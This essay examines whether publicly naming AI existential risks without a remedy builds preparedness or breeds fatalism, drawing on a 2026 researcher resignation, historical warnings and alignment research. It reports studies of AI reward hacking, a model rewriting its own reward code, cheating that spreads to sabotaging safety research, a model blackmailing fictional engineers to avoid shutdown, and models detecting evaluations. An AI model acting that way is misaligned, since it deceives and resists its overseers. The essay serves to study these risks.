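# Naming AI Risks Before Solutions Exist: Effects on Public Trust and Preparedness

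## What it means to name an AI risk before there is a remedy

Researchers have warned since at least 1960 that machines might one day act against human interests faster than people could stop them. Most of them had no tested way to prevent the harm they described, and several said so. Scientists also had to consider whether to speak publicly without a remedy when they faced nuclear weapons, epidemics and climate change. Warnings about AI often concern an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nobody could learn from such an event afterwards, so any preparation has to happen before it.

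### The statements of September 2026

The question reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a huge amount of text. In a thread on X, quoted at length in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people and can build better versions of itself. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is a claim about his colleagues' beliefs, not a forecast, so an honest survey of the staff could confirm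 or refute it now. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put the views of his resignation post at over 115 million a day later.

In the thread, Coxon urged researchers at the laboratories to "call for different conditions" but said little about what those should be. He was more specific in interviews. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he thought informal deals among American laboratories to pace their work had become more conceivable, and he suggested "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which is hard to reconcile with his accusation that neither company is acting responsibly. He probably regards the race itself as irresponsible.

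Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system do what its makers intend, even when it is cleverer than they are. Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade was above 10%, and he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He called the risk from present models low, but worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible rivals.

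Within days, Anthropic's chief executive published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It listed the risks as loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Amodei had become convinced that the industry must slow down because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face that summer without being asked to. His most definite forecast was of a sooner and smaller harm than Hubinger's. He feared that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

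Amodei attached a three-step plan. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks, so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators, because everything else needs the consent of rivals or governments. Sam Altman, chief executive of its rival OpenAI, said he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Evaluators can catch a company that breaks its own rules but cannot align a superintelligence, and Amodei did not claim otherwise. He hoped that slower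 progress would allow another year or two for research that might achieve alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel dated November, reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. It also sketched legislation that would include audits and speed limits on self-improvement.

### Early warning, remedy, trust and preparedness

An early warning is a public statement that advanced AI may cause a particular harm, made when no remedy for that harm exists. A remedy is a tested technical or institutional means of preventing the harm. A promise or a plan to find one does not count as a remedy.

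The word "tested" matters here. Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, so nobody can test a safeguard against one. Tests have to use weaker systems or smaller harms, and someone then has to argue that the results carry over. Amodei is betting that they do when he calls current models a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong with stronger ones.

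Coxon's temporary ban is harder to classify. A model that nobody builds cannot harm anyone, but nobody has tested an arrangement that would make every capable developer in every country comply, so under the definition above a ban is still a plan. Some of the quarrel over his resignation comes from disagreement on this point, because someone who thinks "don't build it" is already a remedy will reject the description of Coxon as a man with a problem and no solution.

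Trust means willingness to rely on a source. It has two parts, belief in what the source says and confidence in what it does, and a person can have either without the other. For example, someone might believe Anthropic when it describes a danger but doubt that it would give up revenue to avoid it. Preparedness means the research, rules, institutions and plans in place before the harm occurs. Public concern means how much people worry, and it is distinct from both trust and preparedness.

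Concern, trust and preparedness can move in different directions. In his posts, Hubinger expressed great concern, evidently trusted his employer's efforts, and said flatly that his employer was unprepared. Many Americans share the concern but not the trust. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% said they worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, while federal action remained scant. Preparedness can also come before concern. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began work on a risk-management framework for AI before ChatGPT existed, when few voters gave the subject any thought. The framework is voluntary and only modest preparation, but it was not a response to widespread public fear.

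A claim that warnings "work" or "backfire" is incomplete unless it specifies the outcome. If a warning doubles the number of worried people but no official drafts a rule, it has raised concern without improving preparedness, and whether that counts as success depends on what the speaker wanted.

### A short history of AI warnings

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), published one of the first such warnings in *Science* in 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* argued that machines that learn can arrive at strategies their programmers did not foresee, and that they act so quickly that human criticism may come too late. People should therefore be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Wiener had no method for making understanding of machines advance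 in step with their performance, but he advised that it should, which is close to what Amodei asked for sixty-six years later. Within months, Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose program had learned to play draughts, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and only carries out its programmers' intentions, an early form of the complaint that AI warnings are overblown.

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described what he called an "intelligence explosion". A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Meeting that condition is the hard part, and Good did not solve it. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, nevertheless opens with the claim that human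 survival depends on building such a machine early.

For decades afterwards, few people followed these ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought them to a wider audience in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon read it at school. The general public took an interest only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In the spring of 2023, more than 27,000 people signed an open letter urging laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Amodei now says that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones.

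That May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had helped make modern AI possible, left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. He was unusually open about having no remedy to propose. "I'm not sure there is a solution," he told a conference at MIT, according to Fortune (2023). In a Guardian interview quoted in another Fortune (2023) article, he called himself "not a policy guy" and said that people facing climate change can at least be advised to stop burning carbon, but that he could see nothing so simple for AI. MIT Sloan reports that he spoke out in the hope that others would join forces and "think hard about it", in case a solution could be found. Since he was asking people to help look for a remedy, it would be odd to fault him for not having one.

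At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that the world should give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and others signed it, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Test for humans* reported, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no proposal, which probably helped to gather signatures, since people who disagreed about remedies could still agree that the danger deserved attention.

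### Who speaks, to whom, and with what attached

How people should take these warnings depends partly on who gives them. An outside scholar has little to gain from alarm but may never have seen the newest models. An employee has seen them but often holds shares in the firm. A company that warns about its own product has commercial reasons both to speak and to keep quiet. A government can turn its warning into law, so it has less excuse for not proposing a remedy. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that a British Cabinet Office spokesperson who said in September that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" could also say that the country's AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

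| Warning | Speaker | Main audience | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | Outside scholar | Scientists | A principle, no method |
| Good, 1965 | Outside scholar | Researchers | A condition, no method |
| Hinton, May 2023 | Former employee and scholar | Public | A call to look for a solution |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Scholars and company heads together | Officials and public | Nothing |
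| Coxon, September 2026 | Departing employee | Fellow researchers, then the public | Suggestions of pacing deals or a temporary ban |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Current employee | Public | Nothing |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Company head | Officials, rivals and public | One commitment already made, two plans |

The same person can raise the same worry with different audiences. Nine months before Coxon resigned, Hubinger set out his fears in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025; evhub is his username on the forum LessWrong), which adapted a document for Anthropic's staff. He called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and explained at length why he remained very worried about later ones. In September the worry reached the public on X as a percentage and a few sentences. Gold objects that journalists and other non-technical people hear "10%" from somebody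 with Hubinger's job title and take it for an expert estimate, when no field has a track record of predicting such events. This is a fair objection to how people interpret the number, but it hardly applies to the long post for specialists.

The objections to a warning depend partly on whether it comes with remedies. Amodei published an essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Hubinger's post could not be recommended on that basis, so the objection that a warning leaves people with nothing to do applies fully to Hubinger and much less to Amodei. Amodei is more exposed, though, to the suspicion that his remedies suit his company.

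In practice people conflate these cases. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports critics' charge that Anthropic and OpenAI hype their products to raise their valuations and to invite rules that favour large incumbents. The charge concerns companies, but the article is about three individuals, one of whom had just left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested (he still holds equity in OpenAI). Hindustan Times reports that some AI enthusiasts go further and treat the resignation as part of a coordinated plot. A company's motives and a departing employee's motives need separate evidence.

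People also confuse timescales. Anthropic's formal risk assessment of August 2026 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models as low, though with less confidence than before, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. The assessment covered the systems Anthropic had, while the figure Hubinger gave a few weeks later covered the coming decade. He had himself called the present risk low. If readers miss this difference, the company can seem to have contradicted itself.

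### The main positions

People who favour early warnings argue that nobody will solve a problem until someone names it. Others answer that warning of a danger without offering a remedy breeds fatalism. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, praised Coxon's courage but condemns predictions of armageddon as irresponsible, and the software engineer Bryan Cantrill says much the same of technologists who spread fear. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspects that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Another worry is that if the named harm does not arrive, the public may ignore the next warning, even if it is right. Some critics are troubled less by the warnings than by the reassurance companies offer with them, because an announced safeguard can lead people to believe that a danger is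 under control when it is not.

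## The case for naming dangers early

There are four separate arguments for naming dangers early, and someone could accept only one of them and still think Coxon was right to speak. But if talking about a danger draws people into building it, an early warning could do more harm than silence, and this objection threatens all four arguments.

### Research needs a stated problem

Nobody can run an experiment on "AI might kill us all". An experiment needs a smaller question and a way of telling success from failure. Six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to supply such questions in 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described an accident as a case where designers had one task in mind and the system they built for it did something harmful and unexpected. They listed five research problems and illustrated each with a robot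 that cleans an office:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** The designers reward the robot for an environment free of messes, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
- **Scalable oversight.** People cannot check every decision, such as whether an object on the floor is a sweet wrapper or somebody's phone, so the robot has to learn from infrequent checks.
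- **Safe exploration.** The robot should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The discussion of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates why stating a problem is useful. The obvious fix is to penalise a robot in proportion to d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the present state and the starting state, but the robot would then also resist changes made by other people, because those increase the distance too. A better penalty compares the future under the robot's plan with the future in which it does nothing. Someone then has to define "nothing", since a robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box could cause harm. Each fix exposes another difficulty, and a newcomer can start work on any of them.

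Reward hacking has had the more eventful history since. Later in 2016, Amodei and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI, described a video-game boat that learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It caught fire and never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players. In 2017 DeepMind released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds for testing this and similar failures. The same year, a team that included Amodei had people compare pairs of short clips and trained a system to infer the reward from their choices. Developers later used this method to turn raw language models into chatbots. The method did not eliminate reward hacking, and one simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that human judges would think it had grasped the object.

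Experiments with language models produced more worrying results. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, the first of which rewarded flattery. In well under 1% of trials, the model went on to rewrite the code that computed its own reward, which nobody had trained it to do. In late 2025, another Anthropic team found that a model that had learned to cheat on realistic coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research. Inoculation prompting is a partial defence. Trainers tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this particular exercise, and the cheating then spreads less to its other behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues counted this among the best defences available.

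In 2026, nobody had a general solution to harmful misalignment. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can increase or reduce a model's harmful behavior under reinforcement learning (training by reward), depending on how researchers design the training environment.

The 2016 paper probably made this work happen sooner and gave it a common vocabulary. Other researchers took up its list of problems and improved it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark and arranges its own advice under the same five headings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems to real cases and looked for what the definitions had missed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a later list of "unsolved problems", by Hendrycks and colleagues, that widened the field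 to include monitoring and the security of the surrounding systems. But the 2016 paper doesn't deserve all the credit, because engineers had known for decades that optimisers exploit loopholes, and companies would have run into reward hacking anyway, since it spoils their products.

Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided discussing superintelligence because they thought such extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Their paper is a good precedent for describing a danger to people who can work on it, but not for writing about one in a thread on X.

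### Remedies take time

Ten years of work on reward hacking have not produced a cure, which is a reason to start early. Norbert Wiener's reason was the speed of learning machines. He compared their users to a driver who sees the wall only after the car has hit it. He also imagined a machine that plans a war by the rules of a war game. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. By the time anyone notices such a mistake, it may be too late to work on a remedy.

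In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that when to start worrying about a danger depends on how long a remedy takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to respond. In a comparison retold in TIME's *Stuart Russell*, aliens email humanity to say that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and they receive an out-of-office reply. Russell also doubts that there will be much warning with AI. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, the day after Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine".

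Baum's *In order to prepare for the impact of AI* compares the odds of an AI catastrophe with those of an asteroid collision. The US Congress had NASA track large asteroids although the odds of a collision are around one in 5,000 per century, and Baum thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe over the coming century could be as high as one in a hundred or even one in ten. The comparison is weaker than it looks because astronomers can calculate orbits and count craters, whereas Baum's figure is a judgment based on the pace of research and the strength of expert concern.

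David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can steer it easily but do not know enough about its effects to choose a direction. By the time the effects are plain, firms, jobs and habits have grown up around it, and changing course has become slow and expensive. An early warning is an attempt to escape this dilemma by getting some of the knowledge sooner, but early knowledge is often wrong. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the most serious problem with the motor car was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. He therefore put little faith in forecasting and advised people to choose technologies, and ways of introducing them, that they could still correct after a mistake.

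An invented example shows how much an early start can help. Suppose that a remedy takes 8 years of work, and that the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 20 years from now. If work starts in *s* years, the remedy is ready in year *s* + 8. The chance that the danger arrives after that is (20 − (*s* + 8)) / 15, or (12 − *s*) / 15.

| Work starts | Remedy ready | Chance of being ready in time |
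|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 8 | 80% |
| In 2 years | Year 10 | 67% |
| In 5 years | Year 13 | 47% |
| In 8 years | Year 16 | 27% |
| In 12 years | Year 20 | 0% |

Each year of delay lowers the chance of being ready in time by about 7 percentage points. This depends on the remedy being slow to develop. If it took only 3 years, people could wait 2 years without lowering that chance, since they would still be ready by year 5, the earliest the danger could come.

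The example also assumes that work done now is useful. Suppose nobody can learn anything useful until AI systems have become more like the dangerous ones, five years from now. Then starting today gains nothing, because the people who start now and the people who start in five years both finish in year 13. Amodei's view that a pause made little sense in 2023 rests on similar reasoning. The history of reward hacking is partly evidence against his view, because researchers learned the technique behind chatbots from simulated robots and video games. Some preparation also hardly depends on the models. A legislature can set up an inspectorate, and the inspectorate can hire and train its staff, before there is anything dangerous to inspect.

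### People exposed to a risk have a right to know

A doctor who finds an incurable illness still tells the patient, who may want a second opinion or time to put things in order. People who apply this reasoning to AI say that a handful of companies are exposing everyone, without their consent, to a danger that some of the companies' own staff take seriously. This argument for warning the public would hold even if the warnings did no practical good.

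In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener made a version of the case for naming dangers early. He wrote that he and his colleagues had helped to begin a science with great possibilities for good and for evil. In a passage that Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints, he added that they did "not even have the choice of suppressing" it. He thought the best they could do was make sure a large public understood where the work was heading. Baum similarly argues that people in the field know the technology and will design it, but "must not decide alone" what standards it has to meet. Outsiders can't take part in that decision if people in the field keep their worries to themselves.

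In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies not to punish staff who raise AI risks in public after internal channels have failed. They noted that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved no illegal conduct.

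The right to know includes a right to accurate information about how much the speaker is guessing. A doctor who shares a hunch should tell the patient it is a hunch, and anyone who gives a percentage chance of extinction should be just as clear about how much of it is guesswork. The medical comparison is imperfect, because citizens cannot opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse a treatment. The information is still of some use to them, since they can vote and protest.

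### A prophecy of doom made to prove false

The philosopher Hans Jonas believed that people discover what they value when they see it threatened. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, in English 1984), he based a method on this idea and called it the "heuristics of fear". Modern technology has effects so remote that nobody has lived through them, so people don't fear them spontaneously. Jonas concluded that people have a duty to imagine the remote harm and then to let it move them. Where forecasts conflict and humanity's survival is at stake, he gave the bad forecast more weight than the good one, because no gain could make up for extinction.

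The abstract of Jonas's essay *The Heuristics of Fear* says he hoped to be "a Cassandra in reverse". Nobody believed Cassandra's true prophecies, whereas Jonas wanted people to believe his and make them false by acting on them. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote, and he thought it the height of injustice to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy and Faith* describes the purpose of such a prediction as practical, not theoretical.

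If a predicted harm never comes, anyone who warned of it can claim credit for preventing it. This is fair to people whose warnings worked, but it is also very convenient for those who were simply mistaken. A warner who wants the credit has to show what people did because of the warning, and that these actions averted the harm.

In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy asks why warnings so often fail. He rejects the usual answer that people lack information, and argues that they know about the catastrophe but do not believe what they know. He writes that scientists had warned of the consequences of global warming for more than a quarter of a century without being heeded.

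He found a way forward in a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah, tired of predicting a flood that nobody takes seriously, dresses in mourning and goes into the city. People ask who has died, and he tells them that they have. They ask when, and he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and offers to help build an ark, so that the prediction "may become false".

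Noah gets through to the carpenter by speaking of the flood as settled, but a prophet who claims to know the one future that will actually happen is wrong if people believe him and prevent it. A traffic bulletin avoids this problem because it forecasts how congested the roads will be if drivers keep to their plans, and it isn't wrong if enough of them change those plans. Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, therefore describes the prophet as looking for a fixed point, an announcement that people react to in a way that makes it come true. A prophet who wants to prevent a disaster can't simply announce it, because that announcement is a fixed point only if he fails.

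Dupuy's answer, "enlightened doomsaying", is to announce a future that contains both the catastrophe and its avoidance, giving the catastrophe as little weight as possible. His model is the near miss, such as the several dozen times the world came very close to nuclear war during the Cold War and later. Robert McNamara, a former US defense secretary, concluded that luck had saved everyone. Dupuy suspects that the near misses also helped, by keeping people frightened enough to be careful. He developed the theory in a 2002 French book, since published in English as *How to Think About Catastrophe* (Dupuy, 2022).

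Dupuy's idea that time forms a loop is hard to accept, but his practical advice doesn't depend on it. In 2020 he criticised the French "collapsologists", one of whom had declared that globalised society was certain to collapse by about 2030. He thinks that people who call a catastrophe certain discourage their listeners from acting and so help to bring it about, and that optimists who are sure everything will work out do the same damage. A warning has to leave the outcome open. Coxon's "could kill us all" and Hubinger's 10% both do this, though they may have other faults.

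### Warnings that attract builders

In February 2023 Sam Altman posted that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). Yudkowsky is one of the best-known people warning that such AI would kill everyone. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone respectable took the subject seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman was at least partly teasing, but the online discussion *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* lists his post first, and the history supports some of his claims.

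Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. Musk had been recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Altman and Musk launched OpenAI with several others in December. Five years later Amodei and a group of colleagues left, largely over disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic. All these people took the warnings seriously and concluded that the danger made it important for the right people to build AI.

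Bostrom himself had described this sort of harm in a 2011 paper on "information hazards", meaning risks that arise from spreading true information. These risks can come from specific data, such as the genome of a deadly virus, or from a general idea without any details. He used the term "attention hazard" for cases where the information is already public and the harm comes from pointing out that it matters. Superintelligence fits that description well, since Good's idea had been in print for decades before Bostrom and others persuaded people that it mattered.

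The race to build AI had causes other than the warnings. Neural networks began to beat other methods at recognising images in 2012, and the money in such results would have attracted builders anyway. Altman's worry about Google makes sense only because Google was already well ahead. Also, if everyone who is worried about AI stays out of the conversation and the field, the people who are not worried will run the field. Wiener made much the same point about suppressing cybernetics.

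### Warnings as training text

A newer form of the objection concerns the models themselves rather than ambitious founders. Language models learn from internet text, which includes many predictions that AI will deceive its makers and seize power. A model playing the role of "an AI assistant" may base that role on those predictions. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A Google DeepMind researcher who studies it said in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that it was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

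*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, from the AI Futures Project, summarises some early evidence from Anthropic. Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Claude on fake documents in which Claude constantly cheated on its tasks, and another on fake documents in which it never did. The version trained on the cheating documents cheated more, but even simple further training in good conduct removed most of the difference. Transformer also reports an unplanned case from the training of Claude 4, when Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because it had been trained on the transcripts.

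Tice and colleagues trained four small models from scratch that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The harmful action always served some goal that a machine might have of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. For one group of scenarios, the researchers wrote matching documents to add to the training text. They wrote none for the other group, to see whether any effect would spread to it.

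| What the model read | Harmful choices, matched questions | Harmful choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 31% is the best evidence for the objection, since it concerns text that people wrote. But the filter removed about 9% of all the documents, including nearly everything about AI and a good deal of science fiction, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from losing the warnings. Adding documents about misbehaving AI, to about 1% of the training text, slightly increased harmful choices, but not on the held-out questions. After the usual further training, the model trained on these documents throughout made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary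 one. The increase did last in some versions where the researchers added the documents only near the end of the initial training. The models were small, each was trained only once, and the questions offered only two choices. Tice and colleagues warn against reading too much into the results.

The helpful documents had a far larger effect than the harmful ones. Many of them named the danger by describing an AI that considers a harmful action, sees why it is tempting and decides against it. The filtered training data contained almost nothing about such choices, and the model trained on it did much worse.

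The objection reached more readers in May 2026, when the economics blog Marginal Revolution published *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026). The post quoted Anthropic's belief that Claude had learned to blackmail from "internet text that portrays AI as evil" and recommended "a positive world view". The blackmail took place in tests, where Claude 4 threatened fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller explanation. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so it did not prepare the model to act by itself with tools. When the model had to do so, it fell back on what it had learned from web text about how an AI behaves, most likely from science fiction. The model behaved harmfully more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which fits this account. Training on documents about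 Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Hubinger, who issued his public warning four months later, co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*.

AI Futures Project, which published a well-known scenario of AI escaping control, had replied to the objection while Claude 4 was still new. It argued that later training shapes a model's values far more than web text does, and that any single essay is "a drop in the ocean". If the effect proved serious, companies could filter their training data, which is much easier than persuading everyone to stop discussing AI. It thought a serious effect would even be good news, because developers could use the same mechanism to teach good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues' findings weaken the claim about later training, since web text shaped the model's behavior where that training had left a gap, as a reader had suggested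 in the comments. But they support the claim that developers could teach good conduct this way. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also supports it, finding that documents about a model's intended principles change what it learns from identical training afterwards. A few companies decide what goes into the training text of the leading models, so they are in a much better position to deal with the problem than everyone who writes about AI.

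### How much acceleration would cancel the gain?

To weigh the objection, suppose in the lead-time example that naming the danger starts the work now but also brings the danger forward by *a* years. The danger then arrives between 5 − *a* and 20 − *a* years from now, the remedy is still ready in year 8, and the chance of being ready in time is (12 − *a*) / 15. Keeping quiet for five years gives a chance of 7 / 15, or 47%, so naming the danger early is better as long as it brings the danger forward by less than the five years it gains. If it brings the danger forward by two years, the chance is still 67%. Harm through training text would mostly work by making the remedy slower to find, and in this example each year of delay to the remedy lowers the chance of being ready by the same amount as bringing the danger forward by a year.

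The example favors the warning by assuming that people respond to it. If the warning has only a probability *q* of starting the research now, and the research otherwise starts in five years anyway, the break-even point falls to 5*q* years. A warning with a one-in-five chance of starting the research does net harm if it brings the danger forward by more than a year.

Nobody can test whether the warnings of the 2000s and early 2010s sped AI up by that much, because nobody can rerun the period without them. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 as a better way to translate, and a company with Google's resources would probably have scaled it up before long even without the warnings. It seems believable that the warnings sped AI up by a year or two, but five years seems too much. Very few people worked on remedies for most of that time,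 though, so *q* may not have been high either. The objection is strongest where a warning excites builders but nobody else.

### Telling researchers and telling the public

The arguments for naming dangers early call for different audiences. Researchers need a problem stated before they can work on it, which is a reason to give them as much technical detail as they can use. This argument concerns the public only indirectly, through funding and recruitment. The lead-time argument also applies to officials, because laws and inspectorates take years to build too. The right to know belongs to everyone exposed to the risk, so a workshop for specialists does not satisfy it. Jonas and Dupuy's arguments also require a broad audience, because they had in mind disasters that whole societies bring on themselves by carrying on as usual.

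The founding of the AI companies suggests that discussing a danger only among experts is less cautious than people often think. Yudkowsky's early readers were a small, technically able group with a few rich investors nearby, and such a group is much more likely to start a new laboratory than a newspaper's readers are. Hardly anyone who read about Coxon's resignation in the news could start a rival to Anthropic, but most of them could write to a legislator.

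A model can learn from a technical forum as easily as from a news site, so the intended audience of a training text makes little difference. The most sensitive material is technical. Transformer reports that in some tests, Claude Sonnet 4 inferred less than 10% of the time that it was being tested, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, thought the likely cause was that the newer model had encountered such tests in training. Alek Westover, who works there, argues for keeping descriptions of security measures out of the training data, so that a misbehaving model would have to work out how to get around them and might make mistakes that people could catch. That is a good reason to be careful with the details of how researchers monitor AI systems, but the public can learn that the monitoring might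 fail without those details.

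## The case that warnings without a remedy breed fatalism

Critics of early warnings argue that fear is useful when it makes people act, and that a warning without a remedy frightens people without giving them anything to do. A newspaper reader who learns that the monitoring of AI systems might fail, for example, can't repair the monitoring. Some people will conclude that the outcome is settled and stop paying attention. This makes the harm more likely, because governments often need public pressure before they regulate a rich industry, and people who have given up don't apply any. The damage may also last, because anyone who finds a remedy five years later will need the attention of people who are used to ignoring the subject.

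### Three beliefs that go by the name of fatalism

Critics use the word "fatalism" for at least three beliefs, and different warnings feed them:

- **Nobody can prevent the harm.** People are likely to draw this conclusion from a warning that calls the catastrophe certain or the technical problem insoluble. Hinton's warning of 2023 came close, although he was asking people to look for a solution.
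- **Ordinary people cannot affect it.** This belief comes from warnings that present the danger as a research problem for specialists, or as something for company heads and governments to settle among themselves. Amodei's three steps are all for companies and governments. A reader who agrees with every word of his essay still has little to do except vote.
- **The technology is coming whatever anyone decides.** Talk of races feeds this one. Developers often say that if they stopped, a less careful rival would carry on, and anyone who believes them has little reason to protest.

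Someone can hold one of these beliefs without the others. A citizen may think she has no influence over AI and still expect researchers to make it safe, and she may be right about both. Many people who think AI is inevitable are looking forward to it. The beliefs are most harmful together. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible can still campaign against building superintelligence, and someone who thinks superintelligence is unstoppable can still work on alignment, but a person who believes both will see no point in either.

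### How fear turns into avoidance

The psychological part of the argument rests largely on the work of Kim Witte, an American communication researcher. Before Witte's work, psychologists had spent decades studying fear appeals (messages that stress a danger to change belief or conduct). In many studies, people complied more as the message became more frightening, but in others the message backfired. *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain both results, and *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applied it to environmental and technological hazards.

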